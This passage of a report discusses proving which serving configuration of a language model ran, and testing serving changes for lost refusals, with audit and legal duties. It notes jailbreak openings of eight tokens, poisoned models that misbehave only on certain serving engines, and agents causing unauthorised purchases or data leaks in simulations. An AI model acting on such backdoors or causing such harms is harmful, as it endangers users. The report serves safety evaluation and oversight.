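At s = 0.5, ten samples would catch a cheater 99.9% of the time. But a provider could change a random value in its commitment and try again until the samples missed every wrong operation. With ten samples, this would take only about 1,000 tries. Song therefore allows for 2⁶⁴ tries and limits the total chance that sampling misses the fraud to 2⁻⁴¹. This requires

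2⁶⁴ × 2⁻ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹,

so k = 105. The system draws 105 samples from each of three pools, which cover processing the prompt, computing the answer and choosing its tokens, for a total of 315.

A full proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 3,878 seconds on a consumer GPU, about a thousand times as long as the 3.84 seconds it took to generate the answer. The system's best-known figure, 450 seconds, comes from a lighter profile on a larger GPU with a newer proof method. In that profile, 51 samples per pool are enough because an auditor supplies the random seed after the provider has committed, which limits retries. Including preparation, the job took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as inference. At that rate, proving 1% of answers would roughly double the provider's computing work. Song has also tested a 4-billion-parameter model, but with only six samples.

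The system does not support the usual form of speculative decoding, because the token choice has to follow exactly from the target model's logits and a committed source of randomness. Recording the calculation reduced the throughput of the 4-billion-parameter model by 1% to 13%. PyTorch's default settings kept some partial sums in 16 bits, which pushed 2,268 of 3,024 tested results for two types of matrix multiplication outside the permitted error. An honest provider using those settings would therefore have failed its own proofs.

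The main gap in the guarantee, which Song acknowledges, is that violations below the threshold pass. At the default of s = 0.5, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in each pool, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every answer. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money affect more of the computation. Substituting another model makes nearly every operation wrong, and simulated FP8 weights made 68% of the computation wrong. The provider can choose a lower threshold, but at s = 0.1 the proof needs 2,073 samples and takes about 6.6 times as much work.

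For safety, though, changing a few tokens can matter more than changing half of the computation. Kaya's tests on quantized models used compliant openings of only eight tokens to elicit harmful answers. Eight tokens are 1.6% of a 500-token answer, well below the strictest threshold Song lists. Song explicitly says that the system's guarantees do not cover small changes to the output.

FlashProve-Next may also miss some of the cache changes described earlier. Song did not test KV-cache quantization. In long texts, a provider can skip tokens that receive very little attention without exceeding the permitted rounding error. A provider that knew exactly which tokens to skip could save 33% to 37% of the computation at 32,768 tokens, even with the system's extra check on attention.

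A provider could also skip whole layers and still pass the check. If it recorded zeros as the input to a skipped operation, the correct output was also zero, so nothing looked wrong. Song found that skipping half the layers this way saved 38% of the computation but made only 0.01% of it look wrong. The system now also traces each operation back through those that feed it. Song gives both 38% and 98.7% as the share that then counts as wrong, apparently for different ways of tracing. At the default threshold, 38% would still pass.

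### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Whom the user must trust | What the provider must do | Measured cost | Hardware | Access to secret weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference | Chip maker, and whoever reviewed the software | Run every server in an enclave | About 3% to 20% on an H100 | Chips with enclave support | Provider only |
| IMMACULATE | Auditor, and Intel in the prototype | Record logits and prove audited answers | Up to 1% of throughput, plus 400 to 900 times inference per audit | Any GPU for serving | Provider only |
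| EigenAI | Two thirds of the verifiers' deposits, and the makers of their enclaves | Fix the software and publish receipts | About 1.8% of latency, plus reruns | One GPU type for operator and verifiers | Provider and verifiers' enclaves |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography | Prove a whole-number version of the model | About 70 to 90 times prefill for FlashProve | No enclave needed | Provider only |
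| FlashProve-Next | The cryptography and the chosen threshold | Commit to the configuration, record the calculation and prove samples | About 100 to 1,000 times inference per proof, plus 1% to 13% for recording | Tested on NVIDIA GPUs | Provider only |

Attestation is the only one of these methods that a large provider could now apply to every answer from a secret model with moderate overhead. It is vulnerable to physical attacks, which the provider can attempt because it owns the machines. A provider that uses several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, would need enclave support on each kind or would have to leave some traffic unattested, though random audits could cover that traffic. Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they are still too slow for routine use on large models.

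### Does proof of identity say anything about safety?

Proving which configuration ran does not show that it behaves well. In Xu and colleagues' test, Qwen-2.5-7B lost many of its refusals when it ran with an 8-bit cache format. An enclave could attest to that same format, and every signature would be valid.

A safety test alone cannot show that users are served the configuration it covered. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore treat a stable reference as necessary but not sufficient for a safety claim. The tester would include the tested system's measurement in the report, and users would compare it with the measurement of the system that answered them. If the two match, the test results apply to what the users received. If they differ, the results may no longer apply, even if the test was excellent.

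Attestation would not have exposed the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, because the faulty software was what Anthropic had meant to load. IMMACULATE instead checks the calculation, requiring each token to follow from the recorded logits, so the proof should fail for an answer in which the sampler wrongly dropped the most likely token. FlashProve-Next also checks token choices, but would miss the fault if it affected fewer than half of the tokens.

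Matching the configurations matters most when someone has tampered with a model. Song cites research on poisoned models whose outputs change because of ordinary rounding differences between serving systems. Such a model could pass every safety test on the auditor's engine and misbehave on the provider's, even with identical weights. An auditor who tested the full attested configuration would at least be testing the system that users reach.

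## Deciding when a serving change needs new safety tests and notice

Even a provider that can prove which configuration it serves has to decide, at every change, whether its old safety results still apply and whom to tell, and there is no agreed rule for either decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, notes that the field has no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new certification.

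A careful provider could follow six steps:

1. Classify the change by how it could affect outputs.
2. Run the old and new configurations on the same prompts.
3. Test capability and safety separately, against limits set in advance.
4. Release the new configuration to a small share of traffic.
5. Keep the old configuration ready to restore.
6. Record exactly what it tested and what it released.

### Classifying the change

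The class of a change determines how much testing it needs before release.

| Change | Examples | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Exact in theory | New kernel, chip or cache layout | Comparison of logits on the same text, and a short safety test |
| Knowing approximation | 8-bit cache, token eviction, relaxed acceptance of draft tokens | Full capability and safety tests of the exact build |
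| Different model, prompt or safeguard | New fallback model, system prompt or classifier | Full tests, with a separate score for each model that can answer |
| Urgent security fix | Patch for a flaw in the engine | Short tests before release and full tests within days |

Every class of change includes some safety testing because engineers can misjudge a change. In August 2025, Anthropic removed a workaround it thought it no longer needed, which exposed a compiler bug.

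### Setting the limit before the test

If the old and new configurations both refuse all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the new one may still answer other harmful requests that the old one would refuse. If the true rate of these flips is p, the chance of seeing none in the test is (1 − p)⁵²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.6%. The test therefore cannot rule out lower rates with 95% confidence. The *rule of three* approximates this limit as 3/n when no events occur in n trials, which gives 3/520, or 0.58%. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmful requests would answer nearly 6,000 that it used to refuse.

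Only requests that the old configuration refused count towards n. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, Mistral-7B refused about 328 of the 520 requests before quantization, so even if the quantized model had still refused all of them, the upper limit would have been 0.9%.

Requiring no flips at all would also block harmless changes. If rounding alone flips 0.5% of refusals between two runs of the same configuration, there is only a 7% chance of seeing no flips in 520 requests. The provider therefore has to choose a tolerated rate, then work out how many flips the test can allow. With a tolerated rate of 1%:

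- **With 520 refused requests,** the test can allow one flip. A configuration with a true rate of 1% would pass about 3% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.5% would pass only 27% of the time.
- **With 3,000 refused requests,** the test can allow 20 flips. A configuration with a true rate of 1% would pass about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% about 92% of the time.

The larger test distinguishes acceptable configurations from unacceptable ones much better. The provider must set the limit before seeing the results, or it could pick one that the new configuration meets. The provider may also want a stricter limit for requests about biological weapons than for requests for insults.

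Comparing average refusal rates cannot replace this count, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model starts answering 20 requests about nerve agents that it used to refuse, and starts refusing 20 requests for offensive jokes that it used to answer. Its average refusal rate stays the same, but it has become more dangerous. The provider should set its limit only on the number of refusals that become answers, and have someone read each of those answers.

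The measured loss of refusals also depends on the prompts. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench but none in Xu and colleagues' test of longer conversations, in which a user gradually built trust, changed the subject or assigned the model a role. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 75% in those conversations. A safety test should therefore include both single requests and longer conversations. It should also include harmless requests that the model ought to answer.

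### Release, rollback and records

A gradual release can catch crashes, garbled text, broken tool calls and unusually long answers, but it tests refusals poorly because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, and the model should refuse one in 10,000 of them as harmful. A release to 1% of traffic would receive about ten of these a day, so collecting 3,000 would take about 300 days.

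Engineers can't rely on speed measurements to detect a drop in refusals either. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen-2.5-7B checked a draft model's tokens while using a 4-bit cache. Its refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero, but the share of draft tokens it accepted and its tokens per second stayed within a plausible range.

To restore the old configuration, a provider needs the old engine, drivers and settings as well as the weights. If the old engine can't read a cache in the new format, which is possible, it must process the conversations stored in it again. The provider should decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback and who can order one at night.

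The record should cover the same components as an attestation measurement, plus the routing rules and the share of traffic on each configuration. Without this record, a provider cannot tell which configuration a later complaint or safety test concerns.

### What providers have adopted

Anthropic has published the most detailed commitments, but mainly for changes to its coding product. After the complaints of spring 2026, it promised prompt tests and gradual releases. It also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and told its developers to apply instructions written for one model only to that model. Anthropic did not mention kernels or number formats in these commitments. For the serving stack, it said in 2025 that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

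OpenAI has compared Codex's performance on different types of hardware. For a new model, it also runs regression tests, which check that the model resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing. A provider could run the same tests after a serving change.

Labs have publicly adopted gradual releases, rollbacks and some comparisons between configurations. A limit on refusal flips, set in advance and applied to every serving change, is still only a proposal. Providers may have stricter internal rules, but customers cannot rely on them without seeing them.

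### Which configuration a system card describes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives useful detail about prompts and safeguards, and reports the reasoning effort used in many of its alignment tests. OpenAI ran its main safety tests without system-level safeguards to check the model's own behaviour, but the security company Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards on. Readers therefore need to check the conditions of each test before applying its result to ChatGPT or the API.

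A model's safety results can depend on the instructions it is given. OpenAI measured how often models caused harm such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks in simulated workplaces. When the instructions included a policy on asking the user for confirmation, the rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The policy is on by default for users, so the lower figures are closer to what they would experience.

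The card's sections on safety, jailbreaks and health omit the inference engine, chip and number format used in the tests. An auditor could not tell from them whether a later move to an 8-bit cache departed from the tested configuration.

OpenAI also warns that the card's scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and can differ from the scores published at launch. The same model name in two system cards can therefore refer to different versions. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because of a misconfiguration in the tests, which it did not describe.

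Two other cards from 2026, for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Fable 5, give more detail about how safeguards sent some requests to other models. Any card would be more useful if the provider included an identifier for the tested configuration and stated whether customers receive that configuration.

### What the law requires when the name stays the same

*California SB 53* (2025) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

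The act does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to qualify. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

This wording could cover a serving change, but it probably doesn't cover most of them. The act's rule for counting a model's training compute lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", which suggests that its drafters were thinking of training. A new kernel or cache format involves no training. But the reporting rule does not exclude serving changes. Rounding the weights to 4 bits is the easiest serving change to describe as producing a modified version, because it changes the weights themselves. If the rounding also made the model stop refusing many requests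 about biological weapons, a developer would struggle to argue that the modification was not substantial.

SB 53 requires a large developer to justify material changes to its safety framework. For a substantially modified model, the act requires a transparency report. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the law too broadly when they write that it requires developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system.

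The incident rules also would not cover most cases in which a model stops refusing harmful requests. The act's definition of a critical safety incident includes catastrophic harm, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model. A provider that found and fixed a refusal failure before anyone was hurt would normally have nothing to report.

The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A provider could break this rule if it knew that a new cache format had weakened its safeguards but kept citing the old test results. The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which could protect a provider that had not tested the new format, unless skipping the test was itself unreasonable.

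The European Union's rules may apply more broadly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company complies with both SB 53 and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. For models subject to the AI Act, OpenAI will update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training, riskier uses of the model and serious incidents. They do not include serving changes, but a serving change that removed an important safeguard would fit the general wording. OpenAI would first have to know about the loss, which again depends on testing.

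OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It will treat an update as unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. The first exception does not suit serving changes, because a model can start refusing fewer harmful requests without becoming more capable. The framework does not use SB 53's phrase "substantially modified", so its criteria for updating risk reports are the closest guide to how OpenAI would apply that term.

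Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, had a similar gap. It called for a new risk assessment of later versions of a model if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better, but these criteria did not cover a loss of refusals. Google DeepMind released version 3.1 in April 2026.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. For serving changes, the audits could matter more than faster incident reports, because an auditor can check, before any harm occurs, whether a model has stopped refusing requests it used to refuse. Whether auditors do so will depend on the audit's scope.

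Anthropic has proposed a federal rule requiring developers to update system cards when they substantially modify a model. Such a rule would leave the same uncertainty as California's unless its definition of a substantial modification covers the serving stack.

### What outside auditors could check

Ristea and Mavroudis point out that an auditor who cannot tell when a configuration has changed has two poor options. The auditor can repeat the whole audit on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat every later answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system.

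Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that stay valid only while stated conditions hold. Each certificate would specify the model version, safety configuration and *deployment pathway* (how users reach the model), and define what counts as a material change. The company would tell the auditor about planned changes. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review was complete.

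Things that change faster would be checked more often. An auditor might examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each new release or serious incident as it happens, and monitor the API and its configuration automatically. This automated monitoring would cover most serving changes.

For a serving change, an auditor with access to the provider's records could:

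- choose past changes at random and check that the provider classified them correctly
- confirm from dated records that the provider set its flip limit before running the test
- rerun part of the safety test on the production configuration, and compare the flips
- match the configuration record against server logs or attestation reports.

Random selection matters because a provider choosing its own examples could leave out the changes that went badly. Even so, the auditor would depend on the provider's logs being complete. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Under their definitions, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

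Some of this auditing may start soon. The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require a record of serving changes and a safety test for each class of change. The commitments are voluntary, and a company could hire an auditor without giving it access to the serving stack.

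### Notice of every change or only of large ones

Researchers who need to reproduce results have the strongest case for notice of every change. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that if a published finding fails to replicate, the cause could be an error in the original study, a difference in method or a change in the model. Notice would help researchers tell which. Even a change far too small to affect safety can matter to a researcher measuring a difference of one percentage point.

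The main argument against giving notice of every change is that there are too many. Ristea and Mavroudis tracked six OpenAI model names and found 489 different system fingerprints in 60 days, or about eight new ones a day, counting fingerprints shared between names once. Many of the configurations behind them may have been running at the same time, and some may have given the same answers, so the number of meaningful changes was probably lower. But few customers would read eight notices a day, and those who tried could easily miss an important one.

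A provider may also want to keep its methods secret, since a detailed notice could show competitors how it cut costs. SB 53 offers a possible model. It lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from their published documents, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years. A provider could likewise publish a random identifier for each configuration and show the full record only to auditors.

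Providers need to delay describing a security fix, because the description could help attackers exploit servers that don't have it yet. They could change the identifier immediately and explain the fix once the rollout is complete.

Giving notice only when a measured change exceeds a threshold avoids most of these problems, but it relies entirely on the provider's tests. Anthropic's instruction for shorter replies passed the company's first tests, so under a threshold rule customers would have received no notice when the change was made.

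The best solution is to use both configuration identifiers and written notices. Every response would carry an identifier that programs can save and compare. The provider would write a notice only when a change exceeded a published threshold or was of a type that always requires one, such as a new number format for the weights or cache. The identifier should stay the same when a provider moves a request between identical servers, or it would vary as much as OpenAI's fingerprints do.

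A written notice should give the date, the affected models, the kinds of task most likely to change, and how many prompts the model newly refuses or newly answers. OpenAI's September 2026 notice about its image-encoding bug already named the affected models and tasks.
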